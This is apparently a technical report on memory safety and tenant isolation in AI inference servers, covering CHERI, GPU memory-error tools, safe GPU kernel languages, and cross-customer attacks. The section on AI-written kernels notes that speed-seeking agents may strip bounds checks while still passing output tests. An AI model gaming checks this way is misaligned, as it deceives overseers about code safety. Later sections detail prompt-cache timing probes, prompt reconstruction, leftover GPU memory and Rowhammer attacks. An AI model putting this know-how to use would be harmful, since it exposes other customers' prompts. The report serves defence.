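Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarise CHERI's slowdown as 20% to 60%, but only LevelDB in their trial fits that range. LevelDB keeps recent data in a structure full of pointers. Capabilities are twice as big as ordinary pointers, so half as many fit in the processor's cache. Memory use rose by up to 66% in Redis and LevelDB, and hardly at all in SQLite and LadyBugDB, whose indexes consist mostly of integers.

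Slowdowns were much larger in small tests. A lock-free queue shared between threads took almost ten times as long per operation in the worst case, and about 2.5 times as long with more threads. A scheduler might use such a queue to pass requests to workers, but only a few times per step, so the effect on the whole server would be small.

CHERI's supporters attribute much of the slowdown to Morello, which Arm made by adding capabilities to an existing processor core. Some measurements fit this explanation. Morello stores two capabilities only half as fast as two ordinary integers, and a chip designed for capabilities could have wider data paths. The compilers are also immature and turn off some optimisations. But a better chip would still have to move and store bigger pointers.

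In the talk *Progress of CHERI*, Watson (2025), one of CHERI's designers, refers to a 2% to 5% growth in overheads such as memory traffic. Companies have often told Watson's team that even this would use too much energy across a data centre. The range can't be compared directly with LevelDB's 53%, which is a slowdown on one demanding program.

Better evidence may come from simulation. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, say CHERI's effect on performance is understudied because researchers had no simulator that modelled a CHERI processor in enough detail. Their simulator can run CheriBSD, so researchers can now test how much a different chip design would help.

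The earlier example of an inference server with 5 milliseconds of GPU work and 1 millisecond of CPU work per step gives a rough range for the slowdown. A 5% slowdown of the CPU work would make the whole step 0.8% slower, and a 53% slowdown would make it 8.8% slower. Overlapping the CPU and GPU work could again hide most of this. Model weights are arrays of numbers without pointers, so they would take up no more memory than before.

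### What an operator can buy

*Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) describes Morello, which isn't a commercial product, as an experimental board that Arm made in limited numbers. According to *CAPIO* (2025), the board has four cores running at up to 2.5 GHz and 64 GB of memory, less than the 80 GB on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU.

The CHERI chips closest to market are small controllers. CHERIoT is a 32-bit RISC-V design for embedded devices that began at Microsoft. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) announced that the first ICENI chips from the British company SCI Semiconductor were on their way back from the factory, with mass production planned for 2026. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reports that SCI raised £5 million in September 2026 to expand production. These chips can't run Linux or an inference server, but they could run firmware as small controllers inside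 a server.

Larger processors exist only as designs. Codasip, a European company, began offering a CHERI RISC-V core for licensing in 2023, but a customer still has to build a chip around it. In *CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026), the non-profit chip developer lowRISC announced a free design that can run Linux. The design currently runs in simulators and on programmable test boards. lowRISC has funding for the project until 2028 and is looking for partners to manufacture the design.

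The RISC-V standard for CHERI was also still a draft in May 2026. Its status was "Stable", which comes before "Frozen" and "Ratified" and still allows changes. In October 2025, RISC-V International's architecture committee was discussing how to organise the CHERI extensions, according to the organisation's *RISC-V Tech Journal*.

A server chip would also have to work with NVIDIA's software. *NVIDIA ata CUDA a RISC-V y el hardware abierto cambia de mapa* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that NVIDIA requires a RISC-V processor that hosts CUDA to support RVA23, a standard set of features. RVA23 includes hypervisor support, which is still experimental in the draft CHERI standard. A chip that supports both CHERI and RVA23 is therefore probably several years away.

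Potential users also report a lack of chips, including ones that can run Linux, and *CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, 2026) puts this first in a provisional list of obstacles.

### Capabilities inside a GPU

A CHERI processor protects only its own memory accesses. A GPU that writes to the wrong place in the host's memory can still corrupt data there, but it can't forge a capability, because its write would clear the tag. Preventing errors within the GPU's own memory requires protection in the GPU.

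Cambridge researchers have added CHERI to an experimental RISC-V GPU. The main difficulty is register storage, because a GPU keeps the registers of thousands of threads on the chip at once. In a 32-bit design, a capability needs 65 bits instead of 32, so making every register wide enough to hold one would increase register storage by 103%.

GPU threads run in groups that carry out the same instruction, often on different parts of the same array. Their pointers then have different addresses but identical bounds and permissions, which a GPU can store once for the whole group. If all 32 threads in a group always shared them, the extra storage would fall from 103% to about 3%. In real programs, bounds or permissions sometimes differ within a group, so the hardware also needs a slower way to handle those pointers.

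The draft RISC-V standard allows accelerators to use their own capability formats, which should make such designs easier. Other researchers are working on GPU memory safety without CHERI. *GPUArmor* (2025), for example, proposes combining hardware and software. These efforts would help operators who buy NVIDIA GPUs only if NVIDIA adopted them.

### Is waiting for CHERI worthwhile?

Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped design CHERI, argue that it may be the fastest route to widespread memory safety because so much C and C++ code already exists. The porting trials support this argument. If a 200,000-line inference runtime needed changes at the same rate as Redis, programmers would have to change 100 lines. Even if each line took a full day, the work would cost about $120,000 at $150 an hour, compared with the earlier estimate of $600,000 for a Rust rewrite.

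However, an operator pays for CHERI's slowdown every year. On a fleet that costs $10 million a year, a 0.8% slowdown costs about $83,000 annually and an 8.8% slowdown about $880,000. The slowdown would therefore cancel the $480,000 saved on porting in almost six years in the better case and about six months in the worse one, ignoring any extra price for the chips. Whether CHERI is cheaper than Rust for a single program thus depends largely on Morello's disputed performance.

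The case for CHERI is much stronger in the layers below, such as the kernel. Linux has more than 40 million lines of code. Rewriting it would cost over $120 million at $3 a line, and probably much more because kernels are hard to test. One port to CHERI would protect every program that depends on that kernel. CHERI could also help companies that have already moved to Rust by limiting the damage from mistakes in unsafe Rust.

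Chipmakers have little reason to build CHERI servers until customers ask for them, but customers can't easily test or order servers that don't exist. Watson and colleagues call this a market bootstrapping problem and propose common standards for memory safety, so that buyers can state their requirements in contracts. A large cloud company could also solve the problem by ordering its own chips.

In late 2026, spending on CHERI buys an operator effectively no assurance, because no suitable server is for sale. Developers can still compile their code for a CHERI emulator and fix the places where the code loses capabilities. The emulator may also reveal some memory errors, though ordinary testing tools already find many of them.

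## Experiments on memory errors in GPU code

GPU kernels do most of the arithmetic in a serving stack, and the hardening measures for CPU code don't protect them. In 2026 tests, NVIDIA's main memory checker missed 126 of 144 deliberately inserted errors. Safer languages for GPU kernels have begun to appear, and NVIDIA's Rust system nearly matched the speed of unchecked code on the few kernels tested so far.

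### How a GPU thread finds its data

A program starts a GPU kernel as a grid of blocks, each with up to 1,024 threads. All the threads run the same code, and each computes which data to process from its block's number and its position within the block. The kernel below is meant to triple 512 numbers.

```cpp
__global__ void scale(float* a, size_t n, float s) {
    size_t i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
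    if (i <= n)                       // mistake: should be i < n
        a[i] = a[i] * s;
}

scale<<<3, 256>>>(a, 512, 3.0f);      // 3 blocks of 256 threads
```

The launch starts 768 threads, so 256 of them should do nothing. The first of these, thread 0 of block 2, has `i` = 2 × 256 + 0 = 512. The faulty test accepts this index, so the thread triples the number just past the end of the array.

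A GPU manages memory in pages and normally reports a fault only when a program uses a page that doesn't belong to it. The memory just past `a` often holds another buffer of the same program, so the write succeeds. NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* describes a test of a similar kernel, which ran to the end and printed correct results.

CUDA programs mainly use three kinds of memory.

| Memory | Which threads can use it | Typical contents in an inference server |
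|---|---|---|
| Global | All threads of the program | Weights, KV cache, inputs and outputs |
| Shared | Threads in one block | Small pieces of matrices in current use |
| Local | One thread | That thread's own variables and return addresses |

*GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) tested out-of-bounds accesses, which indexing errors can cause, on an NVIDIA RTX 3080. It showed that such an access in one kind of GPU memory can reach another kind, and that one thread can access another thread's local memory.

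Memory errors in GPU code rarely cause a fault. In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026), Singh, Lee and colleagues wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate error, and ran them on an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200. Of the 108 programs with an out-of-bounds access, 104 read or changed the wrong data on all three GPUs.

### Attacks that start from a GPU memory error

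*Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (2015) showed that an overflow on a GPU could overwrite function pointers, which determine what code runs next, but did not identify a concrete threat. In 2021 another team used memory errors on two older gaming GPUs, a GTX 950 and a GTX 1050, to stop parts of a neural network from working. According to *ShadowScope* (2025), the network's predictions became no better than random guessing.

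Early researchers thought that GPUs kept code and data apart, which would stop attackers from running their own code. Guo and colleagues found that newer GPUs can run data as code and let programs overwrite code. NVIDIA's GPUs also lack the guard values that CPU programs use to detect stack overflows. In tests on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT, changing weights in the first layer reduced accuracy almost to the level of random guessing. When the attacker couldn't choose the new values, accuracy hardly changed.

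In these model tests, the researchers assumed a program with a suitable flaw, so the results show how much damage an error can do, but not how many real servers have one. Guo and colleagues cite an older survey that found 13 buffer overflows in 7 of 175 GPU programs, but they knew of no exploitable memory error in the GPU code of machine-learning frameworks.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, have since found real memory errors in those frameworks. Their fuzzer generates unusual but valid combinations of tensor sizes and settings, and runs them on an H100. It found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those, all in PyTorch, corrupted memory or read the wrong data without an error message. Common causes were launching the wrong number of blocks and faulty boundary checks, as in the example above.

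Most of these bugs are in convolution, pooling and padding operations, which are more common in image models than in language models. Some also need extreme sizes, such as an output more than 67 million elements wide, which a customer who sends only text usually can't request. None of these experiments used a customer's request to take control of a GPU in a production inference server. But vLLM's overflow with very long inputs suggests that an ordinary request can trigger at least some such errors.

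### What the checking tools catch

NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer adds checks to a GPU program as it runs. Its main tool, memcheck, tests whether each address lies in memory that is currently allocated. It catches the error in `scale` if the memory after the array is unallocated, but when NVIDIA's engineers placed a second buffer there, memcheck reported no errors.

Singh and colleagues found that memcheck caught 18 of the 144 errors it might have detected. It missed every overflow from one field of an object into another, as well as stale pointers to memory that had been reallocated. Two narrower tools in the suite did better. One found all four reads of uninitialised memory, and the other found both data races in shared memory. The race checker missed all three races in global memory, which is unsurprising because NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* documentation describes it as a tool for shared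 memory.

Memcheck caught 20 of the 56 tests in an older set, or 36%, compared with 12.5% on the newer set. The rates differ because the two sets contain different mixes of errors, and neither rate is the chance of catching a bug in real code.

Since version 13.1, CUDA has offered a compiler option that makes each pointer carry the bounds of its buffer, somewhat like a CHERI capability in software. It catches the overflow into a second buffer and can reduce the overhead of checking by almost a factor of ten. NVIDIA says that code compiled this way is only for debugging. Such code uses more registers, which can prevent a kernel from starting.

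NVIDIA researchers had tried a similar approach in *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023). Their tool caught 40 of the 56 older tests and slowed programs by 19% on average, although a few took more than twice as long. *GPUArmor*, written by several of the same researchers, reports a slowdown of almost 36% for cuCatch on a different set of programs.

CuSafe, a newer open-source tool, works on existing NVIDIA GPUs. Lu, Zhang and colleagues report in *CuSafe* that it slowed 44 programs, including two Llama language models, by an average of 13%. On the project's web page, *CuSafe*, the developers claim 100% accuracy on tests they chose themselves.

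Hardware checks could be much faster. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed GPUShield in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*. GPUShield keeps a table of buffer bounds and uses spare bits in each pointer to find the right entry. The latest address format leaves enough spare bits for only 128 buffers, and five of the 28 programs in the *GPUArmor* study had more.

*Let-Me-In* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2025) avoids the table by rounding each buffer's size up to a power of two and storing that size in the pointer. The GPU can then work out the bounds from the pointer alone.

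```text
256-byte buffer:      0x12345600 to 0x123456FF
pointer moves to      0x12345680    leading digits unchanged    allowed
pointer moves to      0x12345700    leading digits changed      error
```

The rounding uses extra memory, and a small overflow into the padding goes unnoticed, though it can't damage another buffer.

| Tool | Requires new GPU hardware | Out-of-bounds errors caught | Stale pointers caught | Average slowdown |
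|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | No | Few | Only until the memory is reused | 72 times as slow |
| cuCatch | No | Most | Often | 19% or 36% |
| CuSafe | No | All, according to its developers | All, according to its developers | 13% |
| GPUShield | Yes | Mainly in global memory | None | 0.8% |
| Let-Me-In | Yes | In all three kinds of memory | Some | 0.2% |
| GPUArmor | Yes | In global and shared memory | Usually | 8% |

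No GPU on sale includes any of the hardware designs, so CuSafe is the most plausible option for checking a live server. In the earlier example, where the GPU accounts for 5 of every 6 milliseconds, CuSafe's 13% slowdown of GPU work makes the whole step 10.8% slower. That would cost about $1.1 million a year on a $10 million fleet, compared with $5,000 for bounds checks in the C++ standard library. Let-Me-In's 0.2% slowdown would cost about $17,000, not counting the extra memory or any increase in GPU prices.

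### Triton and its masks

A Triton programmer writes code for a whole block of numbers, and the compiler divides the work among threads and manages shared memory. This prevents many mistakes in coordinating threads. The programmer still has to use a mask to specify which positions in the block are valid.

```python
@triton.jit
def scale(a, n, s, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
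    ok = i < n                              # the mask
    x = tl.load(a + i, mask=ok)
    tl.store(a + i, x * s, mask=ok)
```

With 1,000 numbers and blocks of 256, four copies of this program cover 1,024 positions, and the mask turns off the last 24. If the programmer leaves the mask out, the kernel writes 96 bytes past the end of the array. Triton can't prevent this because `a` is a pointer with no length. A mask that excludes too much is also dangerous, because part of the output keeps its old contents, which may come from another customer's request.

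NVIDIA's newer tile languages, which also work on blocks of numbers, mask the edges of an array automatically. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that this masking doesn't prevent. An attention model processes its input in several parallel parts called heads. The kernel should have written each head's result to a different place, but the programmer left the head number out of the destination.

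```text
correct destination:   [batch, position, head]
actual destination:    [batch, position, 0]      all heads write here
```

Every write is within bounds, but the result depends on which head finishes last. Between 98% and 99% of the output was wrong, and about 8% changed from one run to the next. Triton and NVIDIA's Python tile language both let the programmer choose where each write goes, so neither prevents this bug.

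### Why GPU kernels are difficult for Rust

Rust allows only one mutable reference to a value at a time. In a GPU kernel, thousands of threads write to the same array at once. This is safe if they all write to different elements, but each thread calculates its index while the program runs, so the compiler usually can't check this. Launching a kernel also turns Rust's references into raw pointers, so the compiler's ownership checks stop there.

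The open-source projects Rust-CUDA and rust-gpu can compile Rust for GPUs, as can cuda-oxide, an experimental NVIDIA compiler that AI Beat (2026) dates to May. The standard Rust compiler can also target NVIDIA GPUs. Kjeka (2026) announced in *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target* that the compiler would drop support for older GPUs and drivers from July. Elibol and colleagues point out that kernels written with such tools still need unsafe Rust for basic performance techniques, such as using shared memory. The programmer gets Rust's syntax and types but still has to ensure that the most error-prone parts are safe.

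### Dividing the array before the launch

NVIDIA's cuTile Rust, which Elibol and colleagues describe, divides the output among the tile programs before the kernel starts. For example, it might split an output array of 1,024 numbers among eight programs.

```text
out[0..127]       program 0 only
out[128..255]     program 1 only
...
out[896..1023]    program 7 only
```

Each program gets a mutable reference to its own piece, and all programs can read the inputs. The compiler can therefore apply Rust's usual borrowing rule to each piece. In the attention example, the program stores its result in the piece it owns, so there is no destination index to get wrong.

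Elibol and colleagues proved that kernels written in safe cuTile Rust have no data races. A program can write only to its own piece of the data, which no other program can access, and the compiler keeps each program's own accesses to that piece in order. The trusted base includes cuTile Rust's compilers, the code that launches kernels and NVIDIA's CUDA software.

Array bounds still need checks at run time. Checking every access where it happens slowed matrix multiplication by 17% and attention by 22%. The compiler removes checks it can prove unnecessary. It moves others before a loop or to the CPU, where they run once before the kernel launches. This cut the slowdown to zero for matrix multiplication and 2% for attention.

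On an NVIDIA B200, large matrix multiplications in safe cuTile Rust ran within 0.1% of the speed of an unsafe version and at 98% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Small multiplications were up to 3% slower than the unsafe version.

The developers also tested Grout, an inference engine they built on cuTile Rust in collaboration with Hugging Face. It generated 171 tokens a second with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an RTX 5090, compared with 164 for vLLM and 166 for SGLang. With a 32-billion-parameter model on a B200, Grout was also slightly faster at generating text but took 4.5% longer than vLLM to process an 8,192-token prompt.

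Of Grout's 25 kernels, 22 are entirely safe, and the other three contain six one-line unsafe blocks. Rewriting 12 older unsafe kernels changed the engine's speed by 1% at most. But these tests ran one request at a time, while production servers process many together. Grout still uses cuBLAS for its largest matrix multiplications, so much of its arithmetic runs in code that Rust can't check.

### Other languages and their maturity

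*GPU Offload in Rust* (2026) describes an interface in the standard Rust compiler that supports GPUs from several manufacturers. The interface separates the division of memory from the kernel's calculations, so programmers can write typical parallel code without unsafe blocks.

Two new languages, the research language Descend and Modular's Mojo, bring ownership rules to GPUs without adapting Rust. Descend's types record which threads are running and which regions of memory they use, so its compiler can check code written for individual threads. cuTile Rust doesn't support that style. Elibol and colleagues did not compare cuTile Rust's speed with that of either language.

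| Language | Errors excluded | Speed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Many mistakes in coordinating threads within a block | Fast enough for vLLM's attention layers | In production |
| NVIDIA's cuTile Python | The same, plus writes past an array's edge | 96% of cuBLAS | NVIDIA calls its Python tools mature |
| Rust-CUDA, rust-gpu, cuda-oxide | Ordinary Rust errors outside unsafe code | Not compared | cuda-oxide is experimental |
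| *GPU Offload in Rust* | Most memory errors in typical parallel code | "Competitive" | New |
| cuTile Rust | Out-of-bounds accesses and data races in safe code | 98% of cuBLAS | New, optional in two Rust inference projects |
| Descend | Ownership errors, including in code for individual threads | Not compared | Research |
| Mojo | Some ownership errors | Not compared | Commercial |

In September 2026, NVIDIA's *Introducing CUDA Rust* announced official support for Rust but said the support would keep maturing into 2027 and beyond. A company that rewrites its GPU kernels in Rust now should therefore expect to revise them as the tools change.

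### What a real server would have to replace

Attention is the best candidate for a rewrite. Grout already has safe attention kernels, and vLLM's Triton versions have a similar structure. The main difficulty is the KV cache. vLLM's scheduler chooses the blocks for new entries while the server is running, and cuTile Rust needs unsafe code when a kernel can't confine its writes to pieces of memory assigned in advance. Even a safe kernel would use a wrong block number from the scheduler, because the block is within bounds.

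Replacing cuBLAS would make large matrix multiplications about 2% slower. It's probably a poor use of money at first, because cuBLAS gets far more testing than a new kernel would. An operator can reduce the risk more cheaply by checking tensor shapes before each call.

Quantised models store weights in 8 bits or fewer to save memory, and their kernels have to unpack them correctly. Grout's published tests use 16-bit numbers, so they don't measure the overhead of safe quantisation. AI Beat reports that developers who need a custom quantisation scheme still have to write CUDA C++.

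Communication kernels, which move results between GPUs that share a model, would probably be the last to move to a memory-safe language. They often need direct control over threads and synchronisation, which cuTile Rust leaves to CUDA C++. Elibol and colleagues ran all their tests on single GPUs.

For all four kinds of kernel, the easiest improvement is to check sizes on the CPU before a launch. Many of the bugs that Li and colleagues found came from wrong launch sizes or from integer overflows when calculating them. A few comparisons per launch take almost no time and don't require a new language, but they can't catch mistakes in the kernel's own indexing.

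### GPU kernels written by AI

AI agents now write and tune GPU kernels, as vLLM's developers described in October. Elibol and colleagues argue that the hard part is therefore shifting from writing kernels to trusting them. An agent can try hundreds of versions in a day, far more than a person can review.

The usual test compares a new kernel's output with a trusted kernel's output. The faulty `scale` kernel would pass, because all 512 numbers in its output are correct and the damage is in another buffer. Agents that aim for speed may also benefit from making code less safe. Without cuTile Rust's optimisations, removing bounds checks would cut a kernel's running time by about 15% for matrix multiplication and 18% for attention. A test with valid inputs would show no difference in the output.

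The compiler of a memory-safe language rejects many mistakes, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. Reviewers can then concentrate on the blocks marked unsafe, and a company can forbid agents from adding any. NVIDIA published an article in September 2026 on using agents to translate tile operations from Python to Rust, so agents could also help replace existing kernels.

For kernels that stay in CUDA or Triton, developers can run every candidate with a memory checker and put known values on both sides of the output buffer to detect stray writes. The tests should include sizes that don't divide evenly into blocks, because kernels need masks to handle them. Speed is much less important in these tests than in production. Even if checking makes a 5-millisecond pass 72 times slower, a GPU can run 10,000 passes in an hour.

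## Attacks between customers sharing inference hardware

Customers of an AI service usually share its GPUs, and one customer can learn about another's prompts even when the software has no memory errors. In 2024 researchers found that seven of 17 commercial providers kept one prompt cache for all their customers, so a customer could tell from response times whether someone else had recently sent the same text. Giving each customer a separate cache closes this leak, which rewriting the server in Rust would not fix.

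### What customers share

A GPU takes about as long to read a model's weights for one request as for dozens, so an inference server runs many customers' requests together in a batch. The server works in steps, each processing up to a fixed number of tokens, and requests that don't fit wait for the next step. Every customer's response time therefore depends a little on what the others have sent.

The KV cache can link customers more closely. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the stored results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts that begin with the same text can share entries. The server then skips prefill for the shared text. Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the prompt before writing its first token. If customers share the cache, one may get a faster reply because another sent a prompt with the same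 opening.

Some clouds also let several customers take turns running their own programs on one GPU, often in containers. A container has its own files and processes but uses the host's operating-system kernel. These customers choose what code the GPU runs, so they can do much more than send prompts. The boundary between them depends on the driver, the container software and the memory chips.

### Timing tests of commercial providers

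Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a random 5,000-token prompt, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

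Researchers found caching at eight providers. At seven of them, all customers shared a cache, including at OpenAI for one of its embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search). Testing a chat model cost at most $8.44. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

The tests could confirm a guess about a long text, but Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, so they couldn't extract whole prompts.

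### How many queries a reliable test needs

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured how much time a cache hit saves on a vLLM server running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. On an idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds. With realistic traffic from other customers, the gap between typical hits and misses shrank to between 1 and 16 milliseconds, while individual times had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds.

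Suppose an attacker knows the mean times for a cache hit and a miss, which differ by δ. The attacker averages *n* independent measurements and guesses "cached" if the average is closer to the hit time. If the measurements are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong guess is Φ(−δ√*n* / (2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

```text
chance of error = Φ(−δ√n / 2σ)        Φ = normal cumulative probability

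for a 1% chance of error:   n = (4.65 × σ/δ)²
```

| Server | Gap δ | Standard deviation σ | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (assumed σ) | 68 ms | 20 ms | 2 |
| Busy, best case for the attacker | 16 ms | 43 ms | 157 |
| Busy, worst case | 1 ms | 91 ms | About 179,000 |

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on other hardware. The gap is easiest to see with long shared texts, large models and light traffic, and it almost disappears on a busy server.

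Independent measurements are also hard to get. Gu and colleagues point out that the attacker's first query puts the text in the cache, so the next query may hit the attacker's own copy. To measure again, the attacker has to wait until the server discards the entry and the victim resends the text. Providers keep entries for about five minutes to 24 hours, so 157 measurements would take at least 13 hours.

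### An answer from a single probe

Sun and Xiao found a way to get the answer from one probe. When a request skips cached work, every request queued behind it runs earlier by the same amount of time, and an attacker can observe this shift in their own unrelated requests. Because the server works in steps, the attacker can count steps instead of timing a single reply. Other customers' traffic disturbs the count much less than the timing.

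A probe's advantage is the chance of a "cached" result when the text is cached minus the chance of that result when it isn't. A perfect probe has an advantage of 1, and guessing has an advantage of 0. On a server running at up to half its capacity, one probe had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, partly because the server had already discarded some of the victim's cache entries.

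A positive answer is less informative when the guess was unlikely. The researchers estimate that it is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is cached, but at least 14% of the time if only one in 1,000 is. The test works best when the attacker can narrow down the options. In one experiment, a victim asked questions about a set of documents, and the attacker had to work out which of four passages the victim's software had retrieved. The attacker was right 85% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but had the advantage of knowing when the victim asked.

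All of these servers belonged to the researchers, and no commercial service took part. A provider whose servers process more tokens per step would be harder to attack.

### Reconstructing a whole prompt

To recover an unknown prompt, an attacker must guess many tokens correctly in a row. Wu and colleagues did this against SGLang, which at the time moved requests with the longest cached match to the front of the queue. They could therefore tell from the order of the replies which guess for the next token was right.

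In simulations with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one NVIDIA A100, the attack fully or partly recovered the customer's input 99% of the time when the attacker knew the surrounding template. It succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had no background knowledge. An attacker who knew the template could recover a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. ByteDance acknowledged the leak, and the researchers discussed countermeasures with SGLang's developers.

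Recovering free text takes far more requests, so short secrets in a known template are the more realistic target. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack needs 148 to 306 requests per token, or roughly 30,000 to 61,000 for a 200-token prompt. An earlier attack, described in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), needed about 113 requests per token and had an 89% success rate. Gu and colleagues doubted that it threatened real services, because it ran without network delays and had to clear the cache between measurements.

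### Data left in GPU memory

Customers who can run their own GPU code have other ways to learn about their neighbours. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that, on some GPUs, one program's data was still in the small, fast memory that CUDA calls shared memory when the next program started.

Researchers recovered about 181 MB of data per query from llama.cpp running a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD GPU, enough to reconstruct the model's reply with high precision. GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm had the flaw that allowed this, as did some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said theirs did not. By February 2024, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had fixed some products, and AMD was still working on a plan.

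llama.cpp had made no mistake, and a Rust version would have left the same data behind. The remedy is to clear the memory between programs. Programmers can do this at the end of each GPU kernel, but a compiler may delete the clearing code because nothing reads the zeros afterwards. A fix in the driver or firmware is more dependable. It should also be cheap, since the affected memory on the AMD card totals only about 5 MB.

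### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge. Rapidly rereading one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacking program accesses only its own memory, so bounds checks don't detect the attack.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight, but a single flip could reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%, because changing one bit of a 16-bit number can greatly change its size.

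```text
sign  exponent  fraction
 0     01110    0000000000   =      0.5
 0     11110    0000000000   = 32,768      first exponent bit flipped
```

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommends error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits. On these cards, ECC corrects one wrong bit in each 16-byte group and detects two, but it can miss three. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

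ECC was enough to stop the known attacks until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got past it in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards. With ECC on, they caused an uncorrectable error on an A6000 about once an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it, so if a reset takes 18 minutes, the GPU is out of service about 23% of the time. The team also gained full control of the host computer with ECC on, although this took about four days of preparation on a machine with no other users.

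Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. The risk is therefore greatest for clouds that rent out older workstation cards. A customer who only sends prompts can't control memory accesses closely enough to carry out these attacks.

### A container escape without a memory error

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0. The toolkit misconfigured setup programs that it runs with high privileges when a container starts. A malicious container could exploit this to get root access to the host, and so to other customers' containers there. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), versions up to 1.17.7 have the flaw and version 1.17.8 fixes it.

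Most of the toolkit is written in Go, which is already memory-safe. Neither a Rust rewrite nor CHERI would have corrected the configuration. Running each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine would have confined the attacker's control to their own virtual machine.

### Separate caches and their cost

An operator can separate customers' cached prompts by adding a salt, a secret value for each customer, to the keys that identify cache entries. vLLM accepts a salt with each request.

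```text
key 1 = hash(salt,  tokens in block 1)
key 2 = hash(key 1, tokens in block 2)
```

Each key depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes all of them. Two customers with different salts therefore get different keys for the same text, and neither can hit the other's cache entries.

Separate caches make the server repeat work that it could have skipped with a shared cache. Chu and colleagues found that they increased the time to the first token of a reply by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports an increase of about 45% with a 14-billion-parameter model, and much larger increases with smaller models on busy servers. Both teams were proposing alternatives to separate caches, so they had reason to test workloads with plenty of sharing.

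In the datasets Chu's team examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% for one set of conversations to 63% for a set of task prompts. An operator can keep part of the benefit of reuse by sharing only public text, such as its own standard instructions.

Researchers have also tried to stop attackers from learning from a cache while keeping it shared. CacheSolidarity lets a second customer reuse a cached text once, then restricts further reuse. Pennas and colleagues report that it lowers latency by up to 30% compared with separate caches. However, Sun and Xiao could still detect the first reuse with an advantage of 0.98.

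Mirage counts how many different continuations customers try after a sensitive text. Above a limit, it delays replies so that cache hits look like misses. The GPU still skips the cached work, so requests further back in the queue still move forward. Sun and Xiao detect this movement. They didn't test Mirage, but their argument seems to apply to it. Mirage also allows some guesses before the delays begin, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question but probably not to reconstruct a prompt.

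Sun and Xiao proved that, for customers within ordinary rate limits, any benefit from other people's cached text reveals something about that text.

```text
average benefit ≤ R × k × ε

R = range of the benefit      k = number of other accounts with the text
ε = largest advantage that the system allows an attacker
```

If response times range up to one second, one other account has sent the text, and the attacker's allowed advantage is 0.01, sharing can save a customer at most 10 milliseconds on average. If no leakage is allowed, sharing saves customers no time, although it can still save the provider energy.

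Commercial providers now generally limit caches to one account, workspace or organisation. This doesn't separate users whose requests come through the same account, as with some resellers. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that whichever business can tell the users apart supply a separate cache salt for each one.

### Partitioning the hardware

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a data-centre GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors, cache and memory. Programs in different parts compete much less for the same hardware, so they reveal less to each other through timing. But small parts can't hold large models. An 80 GB H100 split seven ways has about 10 GB per part, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for its 16-bit weights alone. Each part also needs its own copy of the model, and the operator can't batch requests from different parts.

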